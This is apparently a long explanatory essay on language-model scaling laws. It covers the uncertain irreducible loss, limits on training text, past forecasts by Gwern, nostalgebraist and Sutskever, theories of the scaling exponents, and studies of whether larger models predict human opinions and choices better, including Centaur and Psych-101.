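Whether a model predicts well enough depends on how far its loss is from the irreducible loss, E, which is the least certain number in the formula. Hoffmann's value for E and the re-fitted one come from largely the same training runs, but they differ by 0.13 nats, which is more than all the reducible loss in the trillion-parameter example.

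Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how well two of the largest open base models predict text. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison uses the loss per byte, which in English is roughly the loss per character. In one setting the text came from educational web pages, and the models saw at most 512 bytes, or about 85 words, before each prediction. In the other it came from web pages collected in August 2026, and the models saw up to about 1,000 tokens. All the figures are in bits per byte:

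| | Educational pages, short context | Recent pages, longer context |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.638 | 0.491 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.682 | 0.481 |
| Extrapolated irreducible loss | 0.593 | 0.458 |

By these estimates, the better model in each setting could lower its loss by only another 5% to 7%.

But nobody can measure the irreducible loss directly. For the recent pages, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took the losses of smaller models from five families, tried many possible values for this floor, and kept those that let a falling curve fit the losses almost as well as the best fit did. These values ran from 0.375 to 0.481. The top of that range is the loss DeepSeek's model had already reached, which the floor can't exceed. So anywhere from almost none to 22% of this model's loss on such text could still be reducible. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this uncertainty their most important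 limitation.

They also describe a way to show, without knowing the floor, that some of the loss is reducible. If several copies of a model train in the same way but from different random starting points, their predictions differ a little, and they can't all be right. Combining the predictions lowers the loss. With three copies of a model with 9.7 billion parameters, the loss fell from 0.644 to 0.628 bits per byte, so at least 2.4% of the copies' loss was reducible. The copies disagree less as models grow, but the disagreement shrinks more slowly than the rest of the reducible loss.

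The floor also depends on how much context the model is given. Majumdar defines it as the uncertainty that remains about the output given the model's input. If Tom's message mentions "what you promised" and Maria made the promise 200 words earlier, a model given only the last 85 words can't determine what the promise was, however many parameters it has. Giving it more of the earlier text would lower the floor.

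The loss also depends on the choice of text. Legal boilerplate is easier to predict than poetry, and the order of the two models in the table reverses between the two settings. The best way to divide a training budget depends on the text too. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for the computation used to train Gopher, Hoffmann's methods recommend 40 billion parameters on one collection of web pages and 73 billion on another. K2's engineers could work with a loss of 1.5, which is below both estimates of E, because they used different text and a different list of tokens.

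A model can be right about everything important even if its loss has a high floor. In Majumdar's example, programmers can choose different variable names for programs that do the same thing, so nobody can predict the tokens with certainty, but a model can still write a correct program every time. Similarly, a model might confidently predict that Maria will apologise without being able to predict whether she will start with "sorry" or "look".

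### Where more text could come from

The larger model in the worked example needs 155 trillion training tokens, and people may not have written that many worth using. When the largest training collections held about 1 trillion tokens, dynomight made rough guesses about how much more text was available. By those guesses, Twitter contained about as many tokens as all the books ever written, and a big project to collect either might have made a training collection ten times larger. The largest uncertainty was how much of the web would be usable after removing spam, menus and other rubbish. If the web had little more usable text than developers had already collected, collections would stop growing at around 10 trillion tokens, but it could also have 500 trillion usable tokens.

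K2's collection has passed the lower figure, though partly with rephrased text. In 2026, Yann LeCun put all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes, which is 50 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or roughly three times what K2 trained on. By Hoffmann's published constants, a model with unlimited parameters trained on only that text would still have a reducible loss of 0.06 nats, about the same as the ten-trillion-parameter model in the example. The only much larger source dynomight could suggest was a recording of every word that anyone speaks. It would include many small promises between neighbours, but few people would agree to be recorded.

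Developers can train on the same text more than once. If a second pass were as useful as new text, training on K2's collection twice would lower the total loss by about 0.8%. The real gain is smaller, because the model has already learned part of what it can from each passage and may start to memorise the wording. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite experiments by Konwoo Kim and others in which, when text was scarce and heavily reused, the combined predictions of several models beat those of a larger single model, so a bigger network was not the best use of computation.

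Developers can also have models write new text. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) suggested that a model could generate hard questions, answer each one many times and then train on its most common answers. This makes sense for sums and programs, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another and a computer can check the answers. It is much less promising for learning about neighbours' habits, because a model's most common answer about how often people keep small promises only repeats what it had already learned.

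The formula doesn't account for the quality of the text, though better text can partly substitute for more text. As dynomight points out, a model that predicts junk very well also has a low loss. Kimi credits changes to the design, data and training method for making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into ability. If that gain applied to the loss, it would have the same effect as using 1.6 times the parameters and 1.6 times the tokens.

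### What people expected

In 2020 Gwern observed that GPT-3's loss was about half of GPT-2's, and asked what a further improvement of about 30% would bring. Under Hoffmann's later formula, that improvement is impossible, because GPT-3's predicted loss is 2.00 and only 16% of that is reducible.

Real models have done better than this suggests, at least on some text. On the recent web pages, K2's loss is about 30% below that of Pythia-12B, an open model trained on as many tokens as GPT-3 but with a fifteenth of the parameters. GPT-3 would presumably have had a lower loss than Pythia, so K2's lead over GPT-3 is probably smaller. The gap between K2 and Pythia also reflects everything else that developers improved between the two models, including the training text, as well as size.

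The blogger nost was much less hopeful in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). He or she agreed with enthusiasts that the loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities, but disagreed about the speed of progress. The forecasts would matter if a noticeably smarter model needed ten times the computation, but not if most of the important abilities depended on a final reduction in loss too small to measure.

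nost, short for nostalgebraist, also had a theory about why progress would feel slow. The loss punishes a model most for the text it predicts worst, so a growing model spends its extra capacity on its weakest subjects. It becomes passable at everything before it becomes excellent at anything. Its blunders get rarer but stay just as strange. GPT-3 had written a summary of a Harry Potter film in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up in a hospital wing, and nost expected GPT-4 to do the same a little less often. Larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal", and little would come of their abstract reasoning.

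The point about speed fits the arithmetic well. The forecast about reasoning was wrong about the systems people went on to build, which in 2026 have solved famous open problems in mathematics. It may still have been right about pretraining alone, which is harder to check. Soon nost had doubts too, and added a note that some abilities had improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters in early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests.

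After Hoffmann's results, Gwern made a new forecast in 2022 that no model using all its parameters for every token would be larger than PaLM, which had 540 billion. The forecast has held for open models, because Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 are all mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Nobody outside the companies can check the closed models. Gwern also thought that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement. He expected this to come from combining language models with search and written-out reasoning, as well as from more computation.

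Sutskever, who made the best-known version of the case for prediction, also changed his mind about scaling. In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he still described the training text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". But he said that this text would run out, and that the age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, was giving way to an age of research. He thought another 100-fold increase in scale would certainly make a difference but would not transform everything. He thought the more basic problem was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

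Multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten would take 100 times the computation. If he meant 100 times the computation, the formula's 3% is at least consistent with his remark. He expected progress to come from somewhere else, so the rapid progress since then doesn't refute it.

### What the successes of 2026 owe to size

Sutskever described the main alternative, reinforcement learning, in the same interview. A model may write thousands of steps before it reaches a solution, and if the solution is graded well, training makes all those steps more likely in future. He had heard, but only from posts on Twitter, that companies were using more computation for this than for pretraining. Hoffmann's formula doesn't include that computation, since it predicts the loss on ordinary text at the end of pretraining.

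Models have also begun to reason at length before they answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning does far more computation on a question than one with the same parameters that answers immediately. Kimi planned several effort levels for K3 so that users could choose how much it reasons. Tools also raise scores. K3 scored 43.5% without tools and 56.0% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many subjects, with the same 2.8 trillion parameters both times.

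Even in GPT-3's day, training a small model further on a task could make up for a large difference in size. nost pointed out that GPT-3, given a few worked examples in its prompt, did about as well on most tests as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned for each task.

When an AI system proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, the proof doesn't show how much the size of the pretrained model contributed. The systems that produced the proofs of 2026 were also trained with reinforcement learning and reasoned at length. Pretraining surely mattered, because it supplied the language and the mathematical literature, and because reinforcement learning can only reward a good step if the model sometimes takes one.

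Mathematics is also the subject where this later training should work best, because a computer can check a proof. Majumdar classes formal proofs as tasks where the question fully determines the answer, and creative writing as a task where some uncertainty always remains. Test scores differ similarly. Where the leading models' scores have converged on mathematics tests, they are nearly perfect, but on most writing tests they have converged well below the maximum. No program can grade Maria's apology the way a proof checker grades a proof. People could grade it, but they would be slower and would often disagree.

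Sutskever doubted that success of this kind carries over even to closely related skills. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thought current models were a more extreme case of the first.

To measure the effect of size, researchers would have to pretrain small and large models on the same text, give them the same reinforcement learning, allow them the same amount of reasoning, and compare the results. Because Moonshot released K2's base model, outsiders can do the steps after pretraining for one very large model, but they would have to pay to pretrain the others themselves.

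## Why a smooth scaling curve does not separate rules from facts

The scaling formula gives the loss a model will reach, but not what the model learned to reach it. Its two shrinking terms are power laws, so multiplying the parameters or the text by a fixed factor always divides the matching term by a fixed factor. This steady decline could come from learning rules or from storing unconnected facts. Researchers have built artificial tasks of both kinds, and the loss falls along the same sort of curve in each.

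### From word counts to a falling loss

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, traces the curve back to how often people use different words. The argument links four regularities (∝ means "is proportional to"):

| Regularity | What it describes | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Zipf's law | How often the k-th commonest word occurs | frequency ∝ k^−a |
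| Heaps' law | How many different words the first t tokens contain | number ∝ t^b |
| Hilberg's hypothesis | The total surprise in the first t tokens, beyond the irreducible part | extra surprise ∝ t^b |
| Neural scaling | The reducible loss after training on t tokens | excess loss ∝ t^−(1−b) |

In ordinary text, a is close to 1. If it were exactly 1, the second most common word would occur half as often as the most common, and the tenth a tenth as often. Heaps' law describes how new words keep appearing as a text gets longer, though less and less often. If b is 0.8, ten times as much text contains about 6.3 times as many different words.

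Hilberg's hypothesis is about a predictor that is given a description of how a text is generated, but none of the text. Part of its total surprise is irreducible and grows in proportion to the length of the text. The rest comes from what the predictor has to learn from the text. The hypothesis is that this part grows without limit but more slowly than the text, as the length raised to a power b between 0 and 1. Hilberg estimated b at 0.5 from very short passages. Later researchers compressed collections of up to billions of tokens and got about 0.8, with little difference between languages.

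Dębowski's derivation has three steps:

1. If words follow Zipf's law, a reader always has rare ones still to meet, and their number grows as Heaps' law describes, with b = 1/a.
2. If each new item brings some information that the earlier items didn't contain, the extra surprise grows with the number of items. This is Hilberg's hypothesis.
3. The excess loss is the extra surprise that one more token adds. When a total grows as t^b, each further token adds an amount proportional to t^(b−1), which is the scaling law.

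The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Dębowski proves only for an idealised kind of text. The third step holds for almost any source, but it only limits how fast the loss can fall.

### A street of coin flips

The idealised text is a Santa Fe process, which Dębowski devised in earlier work. It can be pictured as a description of an endless street of numbered houses, each with a red or green door whose colour was permanently fixed by a coin toss. The text is a long series of statements such as "house 12, green". The writer picks each house at random with Zipf frequencies, so house 1 comes up often and house 50,000 hardly ever.

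The statements never contradict one another, so a reader can learn from them. But no rule connects the houses, so a reader who knows a thousand doors can only guess at the next one.

No learner can predict which house the writer will choose, and that uncertainty makes up the irreducible loss. The colour costs 1 bit of surprise the first time a house appears and nothing afterwards, provided the learner remembers it. The excess loss in bits is therefore just the probability that the next house is new. With a Zipf exponent of 1.25, b is 0.8 and the excess loss falls as t^−0.2. The table compares the street with a source that 100 adjustable numbers describe completely, using the standard approximation that an ideal learner's excess loss is half a nat per adjustable number, divided by the amount of text:

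| Statements read | Different houses met | Excess loss on the street (bits) | Excess loss with 100 adjustable numbers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 340 | 0.27 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 2,100 | 0.17 | 0.0072 |
| 100,000 | 13,600 | 0.11 | 0.00072 |
| 1 million | 85,500 | 0.068 | 0.000072 |

Ten times as much text removes about 37% of the excess loss on the street and 90% with the finite source. Halving the excess loss on the street takes 32 times as much text.

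*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) independently studies the same situation, with a learner that only stores and repeats what it has seen. This learner never generalises, yet its error falls as a power law when the items follow Zipf's law. Hutter also notes that learning a finite number of quantities normally makes the error fall as 1/t, or as 1/√t for some measures of error, while the exponents reported for real networks are below 1/2. He conjectures that any explanation of such slow curves needs data of unbounded complexity.

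Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, drew the same distinction by measuring how much information the past of a sequence gives about its future. This information grows only as the logarithm of the length observed if a finite number of parameters describes the source, and typically grows as a power law if the source needs infinitely many. English appears to be in the second group, because *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* finds power-law growth in the results of Claude Shannon's experiment, in which people guessed the next letter of a text.

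The observed scaling curves don't look like a model completing a finite set of rules, but they can't prove that there is endlessly more to learn. A trillion facts would give the same curve as an infinite number until the text had mentioned most of them. The curve also combines everything in the text, so part of what a model learns could still be finite.

### Rules beneath the facts

A text can contain both a compact set of rules and an endless tail of facts. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a source of this kind. A fixed grammar determines how its sentences are built, and the facts they express come from a growing list with Zipf-like frequencies. For N sentences, the paper's upper bound on an ideal learner's excess loss has two parts. The part for the grammar shrinks roughly as 1/N. The part for the facts shrinks more slowly, as 1/N^(1−s),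 where s lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when more of the text concerns rare facts. The learner masters the grammar early, and nearly all later improvement comes from facts.

Pan and colleagues' reasoning about grammar also applies to any fixed set of rules, including norms about promises. Suppose a billion adjustable numbers could describe the rules of human life. After the 15.5 trillion tokens used to train Kimi K2, an ideal learner's remaining error about those rules would add about 0.00003 nats to the loss. By Hoffmann's published constants, the loss from limited text at that point is 0.083 nats, over 2,000 times as much. The model could have learned the rules long before then, and the scaling curve would look no different.

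This calculation assumes an ideal learner and text in which every token provides evidence about the rules. Real networks can need much more data, especially when rules build on other rules. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes an artificial grammar in which symbols expand into other symbols over several levels. If there are v symbols, m ways to expand each one, and L levels, a network needs on the order of v × m^L examples. With 10 symbols and 5 expansions each, that is 1,250 examples for three levels and about 156,000 for six. The learning curve is S-shaped, so the error barely changes for a long time and then drops quickly. A model could therefore learn a deep rule with more training even if its loss had shown no sign of this beforehand.

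Gwern held that the last bits are the deepest. On the street of coin flips they are the shallowest possible, because all that remains to learn is the colour of doors that almost nobody mentions. But a source with deep patterns can produce the same curve. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, suggest how. Language builds patterns out of simpler patterns, so each level has many more of them than the level below, and people use each one less often. If each level had 16 times as many patterns as the one below and people used each pattern 1/32 as often, the frequencies would roughly follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1.25, as on the street. If learning a pattern also reduced the loss by the same amount wherever that pattern applied, the total loss would fall as it does on the street, but the last patterns learned would be the most complex.

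That version fits Gwern's thesis better than it fits the premise that human life has compact rules. A hierarchy that keeps producing rarer and more specialised patterns is closer to the countless special cases Dreyfus and Dreyfus had in mind than to such rules.

### Theories of the exponents

A theory that predicted the exponents correctly would be better evidence about the mechanism than one that only predicted a power law. Using b = 0.8, formulas that hold for the Santa Fe process give 0.2 for text and 0.25 for parameters. Dębowski compares these with Kaplan's measurements, and Hoffmann's formula supplies two more sets:

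| Source of the exponents | For more text | For more parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Fe formulas | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Kaplan | 0.095 | 0.076 |
| Hoffmann, as published | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Besiroglu's re-fit | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The predicted exponents are about the right size but match none of the measured ones, which also disagree with one another. The formulas require the exponent for parameters to be larger than the exponent for data, and only Hoffmann's published values meet that condition.

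The parameter formula comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which assumes that networks learn in pieces called quanta, each either learned or not. A quantum may be a fact or a skill. The paper also assumes that networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and that these frequencies follow Zipf's law. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times larger holds ten times as many quanta, and the excess loss is the share of the text that depends on the quanta it lacks.

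Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this by training small networks on 500 tasks whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. In each task, the network was given a string of 100 zeros and ones and had to determine whether three particular positions contained an odd or an even number of ones. Each task has a rule, and there are far too many possible strings to memorise. Networks learned each rule fairly suddenly, but the average loss across tasks fell smoothly as a power law, the same kind of curve that learning unrelated facts produces.

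The evidence from language is less clear. Across the six smaller Pythia models that Michaud and colleagues tested, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model didn't fit the trend. Under the theory, that exponent implies that the frequency of quanta falls with rank at a slope of −1.08. To look for quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by how similarly each would change the model's parameters in training. One group involved continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell at a slope of −1.24, which differs from the implied slope by less than their margin of error of at least 0.2. This is weak support, because the same method gave −1.1 on the artificial tasks, where the true slope was −1.4.

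The theory is less accurate about the effect of training length. On the artificial tasks, it predicted an exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates this exponent, though it predicts the effect of parameters accurately. For Pythia, the theory overestimated the exponent, predicting 0.077 when the measurements were between 0.037 and 0.06. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies and judged the evidence too messy to settle whether their theory is right.

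*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) similarly ranks patterns by frequency, with a frontier between those a model has learned and those it hasn't. Adding parameters, text or training steps moves the frontier toward rarer patterns, and whichever of the three is scarcest determines the loss. With a Zipf exponent of 1.25, the scaling exponent for text is again 0.2. The predictions for text closely matched experiments, but the experiments used an artificial task with 1,000 distinct tokens whose frequencies the researchers had set. The theory predicts less about parameters because it leaves one quantity to be measured.

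The best match with real measurements comes from a theory that doesn't use a ranked list of patterns at all. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, argue that more text helps mainly by letting a model use words from further back:

1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^−c.
2. In a collection of P tokens, random noise hides correlations weaker than about 1/√P, so the longest usable distance grows as P^(1/2c).
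3. The uncertainty that still more context could remove shrinks with distance, as n^−g.
4. The excess loss therefore falls as P^(−g/2c).

On TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, g is 0.325 and c is 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. With ten times as much text, the usable distance should be 3.7 times as long and the excess loss 35% lower. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the measured curves, within the margins of error, over most of the range tested.

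Cagnetta and colleagues did not adjust the theory to fit the curves, although they had to estimate g from trained networks. The models they tested could use only a few tens of tokens of context, and the researchers leave open whether the theory holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. Even if it does, the theory doesn't separate rules from facts. A model that can use more context might use it to detect that Maria is breaking a promise, or only to copy the name of the hospital.

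Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, places these results in a longer history. In 1936, the engineer T. Wright noticed that every doubling of the number of aircraft built cut the labour needed for each one by the same fraction. Psychologists have spent a century trying to infer what happens inside a learner from the shape of such curves. Novikov argues that the shape mainly reflects how often different situations occur, and that three mechanisms produce indistinguishable curves. In one example, every situation is equally common, and the curve is a power law only because the learner gets worse at mastering new situations as fewer of them remain.

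Experiments support the claim about frequencies. When Pan and colleagues made all the facts in an artificial data set equally common, the power law disappeared. The loss stayed nearly flat until models reached a critical size, then dropped sharply and levelled off. Wang and colleagues did the same with rules. They used equal numbers of arithmetic problems of ten different lengths, and the loss fell in nearly a straight line during training.

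### Which tokens improve

Average loss can't separate the two accounts, so researchers have to look at the loss on individual tokens. If the later gains from scaling come from learning rare facts, larger models should improve mainly on rare names and details. If those gains come from learning deeper rules, larger models should improve on tokens that take reasoning to predict.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reports the loss at each position in the text. Larger models had lower loss at every position except the first token, which has no earlier text to predict it from. During training, models learned short-range patterns before long-range ones.

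*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compares models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. At the same loss, models of different sizes were improving most on a similar set of tokens, so larger models seem to learn in the same order as small ones but get further. Early in training, every model learned to give higher probability to grammatical text, even if its content was wrong. The small models stopped there, while the larger ones later learned to give lower probability to grammatical text with wrong content. This order is consistent with models learning grammar first and the long tail afterwards.

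Pan and colleagues found the tail directly in a dataset of facts about invented people. Small models learned only the most frequent facts. However long they trained, they failed to learn facts below a certain frequency, which depended on the model's size.

The most detailed evidence on real text comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained more than 110 models with up to 6 billion parameters and tracked the loss on individual tokens. A typical token's loss starts high, drops over a short period and then levels off. Averaging these steps over many tokens produces the smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues had found that most tokens improve at several model sizes. The two findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues fitted only the main drop for each token and ignored smaller ones.

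Three patterns stood out in the order of learning:

- Models learned common tokens early and rare ones late.
- They learned tokens that depend on the last few words before those that depend on more than 256 tokens of context.
- They learned books, papers and general web pages first, then mathematics and factual material, and finally question answering, explicit reasoning and code.

The street of coin flips would produce the first pattern. The third is some evidence against a tail made up only of facts, because the models learned reasoning and code even later than factual material. But code also contains many names that occur in only one project, and models may learn code late partly because of those names. The models tested were also small by current standards, and the tail for a trillion-parameter model may contain a different mixture of rules and facts.

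None of these ways of sorting tokens separates rules from facts cleanly. A better test would compare pairs of tokens that are equally rare and need equally long contexts. One token in each pair would complete an arbitrary detail, such as the birthplace of a forgotten mayor. The other would follow from the story, such as whether an invented character will forgive a promise broken 300 words earlier. If larger models improved mostly on the arbitrary details, the extra parameters would be storing facts. If they improved as much or more on the tokens that follow from the story, that would be evidence for Gwern's view.

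## Whether larger models predict people better

The average loss on ordinary text combines everything a model has learned. To see whether scale teaches models about people in particular, researchers can ask models of different sizes what people think or do and check the answers against records. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, did this with three collections of data:

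- Opinions. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries the same questions, such as how important family is in their lives. The model reads a description of a group (country, sex, age, education, class, religiosity, and whether they live in a town) and predicts how the group's answers divide among the options. The data cover 17 countries and regions.
- Choices in experiments. Psych-101 is a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. In a typical one, a participant chooses again and again between four options that pay different numbers of points. The model reads the participant's choices and winnings so far and predicts the next choice.
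- Answers years later. Americans' Changing Lives questioned the same people in six waves between 1986 and 2019. The model reads someone's earlier answers, for example about how often they phone their friends, and predicts what they said in 2019.

The researchers first tested 85 models with the same design and the same source of training text, a collection of web pages. The models had between 0.2 billion and 12 billion parameters and took between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations to train. For each amount of computation, the researchers looked for the best balance between parameters and training tokens.

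Loss fell steadily with computation on all three tasks. The r² of the fitted lines, which would be 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.97 for the experiments, 0.88 for the later answers and 0.85 for opinions, though a high r² doesn't mean that the improvement is fast. Nobody had trained these models on the three tasks, so they must have got better at predicting people by learning to predict web pages. This supports the second premise, because web text evidently contains usable information about how people choose and what they believe. It also supports the fourth, but only for models as small as these.

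The controlled models were too weak to show how accuracy improves as loss falls, so Ziems and colleagues estimated that relationship using 35 open base models from seven families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They used the controlled models to estimate how much computation is needed to reach a given loss.

### Extending the lines

For opinions, the researchers measured D(p‖q), which makes up the reducible loss, where p is the group's actual distribution of answers and q is the model's prediction. A perfect prediction scores 0, so the lowest possible score is known, unlike the lowest possible loss on ordinary text. The lowest average score among the open models ranged from 0.23 for India to 0.48 for Myanmar.

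Ziems and colleagues estimate that the figure for Myanmar could approach zero with as little as 83 times the computation. They get this from a slope of −0.25, by subtracting 0.25 for every tenfold increase in computation. But their own scaling equation is a power law, so each tenfold increase should divide the error instead. If the slope belongs to that equation, the forecast is very different:

| Computation | Error, straight line | Error, power law |
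|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 times | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83 times | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 times | −0.27 | 0.09 |

The straight line soon gives a negative D(p‖q), which is impossible. Under the power law, reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 5 million times as much computation. Some groups had as few as 30 respondents. On a question with four possible answers, even a model that gave the exact opinions of the whole population would typically differ from a sample of 30 by about 0.05.

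The forecast for the experiments also doesn't account for randomness in people's choices. In the experiment where loss followed computation most closely, the best open model predicted 72% of choices correctly. Ziems and colleagues calculate that about 40 times the computation would lower the loss from 0.7 to 0.2 and raise accuracy to 90%. But people faced with several unfamiliar options choose partly at random, and no model can remove that part of the loss. Hoffmann's formula includes a term for this irreducible loss, which the equation here lacks. A 100-fold range of computation may also be too narrow to show where the curve flattens.

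Progress was slowest on the later answers. The best open model, Yi 1.5 34B, got 65% right with a loss of 0.9. Gaining another five percentage points would require the loss to fall by 0.36, which Ziems and colleagues estimate would take over 1,000 times as much computation. If developers divided the increase equally between parameters and text, as Hoffmann recommended, they would need a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters and 114 trillion training tokens. Models of that size are no longer unusual, but 114 trillion tokens is more than twice Yann LeCun's estimate of all the text on the internet. Kimi K2's training took only about four times as much computation as Yi's, counting only K2's active parameters.

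Ziems and colleagues also project that accuracy on this task can't rise above 77%, by extending the line relating accuracy to loss until the loss reaches zero. But a model with zero loss would give every true answer a probability of 1 and be right 100% of the time. The relationship therefore can't stay linear all the way to zero loss, and 77% is not a real limit. The real limit could be higher or lower, depending on how much people's earlier answers determine their later ones, which studies of life outcomes have tried to measure directly.

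All these forecasts extend far beyond the evidence. K2's training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, some 30,000 times the largest amount in the controlled series. Ziems and colleagues cite a case in which one of them, William Held, predicted a model's loss to within 0.2% from runs 300 times smaller. That is encouraging, but the gap between the controlled series and K2 is 100 times larger. The researchers advise treating their forecasts as rough magnitudes.

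### Experiments where size made little difference

The average for Psych-101 hides large differences between experiments. Ziems and colleagues give two values of r² for each of 22 experiments, one for how closely loss followed computation and one for how closely accuracy followed loss:

| What participants did | Loss and computation | Accuracy and loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chose between options with unrelated rewards | 0.97 | 0.61 |
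| Chose products using more and less reliable reviews | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Learned related tasks that sometimes needed different strategies | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Learned new tasks without forgetting old ones | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Chose between risky gambles | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Chose between options whose rewards were related | 0.00 | 0.75 |

In seven of the 22 experiments, the link between loss and accuracy was weak, with an r² below 0.3. In one more, the last row of the table, loss didn't fall as computation increased. The researchers don't expect scale alone to improve accuracy in at least a third of the experiments.

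This is partly a matter of measurement. Suppose 70% of people prefer a certain £30 to a gamble. One model puts the probability that someone takes the £30 at 55%, and a better one puts it at 70%. Both predict that everyone will take the money, so both are right 70% of the time, although the second has a lower loss (0.61 nats against 0.66). When people are divided, a model can learn a regularity almost perfectly without predicting any more individual choices correctly. Low accuracy on risky gambles therefore doesn't prove that a model has failed to learn how people treat risk. But the fall in loss in that experiment was also too small to rule out chance.

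To test whether the models only lacked training on this kind of data, Ziems and colleagues trained two more series of models, from 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on Psych-101 itself. Larger models still did better on the two experiments they checked where performance had scaled well before. Among the five where it had scaled badly, size helped significantly in only one, which studied whether a preference for immediate rewards affects how people explore their options. The researchers think the models did badly on that experiment at first because its participants were unlike the people in ordinary training text.

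The larger models had no significant advantage on the other four, including risky gambles and learning from related tasks. The results for related tasks went up and down as model size increased, which the researchers treat as noise. They suggest that risky choices may be hard to predict because the same person can treat risk differently from one session to the next. If so, no model of any size could predict those choices perfectly.

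The flat result for options with related rewards may not hold for stronger models. Participants in that experiment could use what they had learned about one option to guess the value of others. Among the 35 open models, those with better general test scores tended to predict these participants better (correlation 0.60). Small models might not have reached the level at which improvement begins.

### Training a model on human choices

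Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, had assembled Psych-101 to train a model called Centaur. It contains more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 model, which has 70 billion parameters, and left all of these unchanged. They added a small set of new parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and trained only those on the choices. Then they tested Centaur on participants whom they had kept out of the training data:

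| Model | Loss per choice (nats) | Average probability given to the real choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' models, one for each kind of experiment | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

The last column uses the geometric mean. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. Llama's result is more relevant to the argument about scale, because Llama had no special training on these choices and still came close to models that psychologists had built to predict them.

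Centaur also predicted choices in some experiments it had not trained on. One had the same structure as a game in its training data, but with a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships looking for treasure on other planets. Centaur's loss on it was 0.51, compared with 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a psychological model. Centaur also did better than Llama on a game with an extra option and on questions about logic, a subject that Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept out of Psych-101.

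In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data to test how much size matters. Size hardly mattered for new participants in familiar experiments. A 0.6-billion-parameter model with enough added parameters did as well as their reproduction of Centaur, which is over 100 times larger.

Size mattered much more in 18 experiments that were not in the training data. Oh and Gobet compared models within two families, Qwen and Llama, and calculated how much a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss:

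| | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Llama | 0.026 | 0.172 |

This is better evidence for the scaling argument than a high score on familiar experiments, since a small model can learn how participants behave in an experiment it was trained on. Predicting their behaviour in a new experiment requires knowledge that carries over, and larger models evidently have more of it. They probably didn't get most of it from Psych-101, because only three of the 14 models trained on that dataset did better on the new experiments than a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that wasn't trained on it.

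The finding also suggests another explanation for the flat results that Ziems and colleagues got after extra training. They tested their models on new participants in the same experiments. If a small model can already predict nearly everything that is predictable there, a larger one has little room to improve. Flat results can therefore mean that models have learned all there is to learn, or that they can't learn it at any size. Telling which is true would require an estimate of how random people's choices are.

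### Choices without human limits

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur under conditions no person could cope with. The model could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven, and Bowers said it could be prompted to respond in one millisecond, according to the magazine Science, as quoted in the blog post *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025). He concluded that the model can't be trusted outside its training data. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Binz and colleagues never put the model through severe tests, and that the most basic limits of the human mind don't constrain it.

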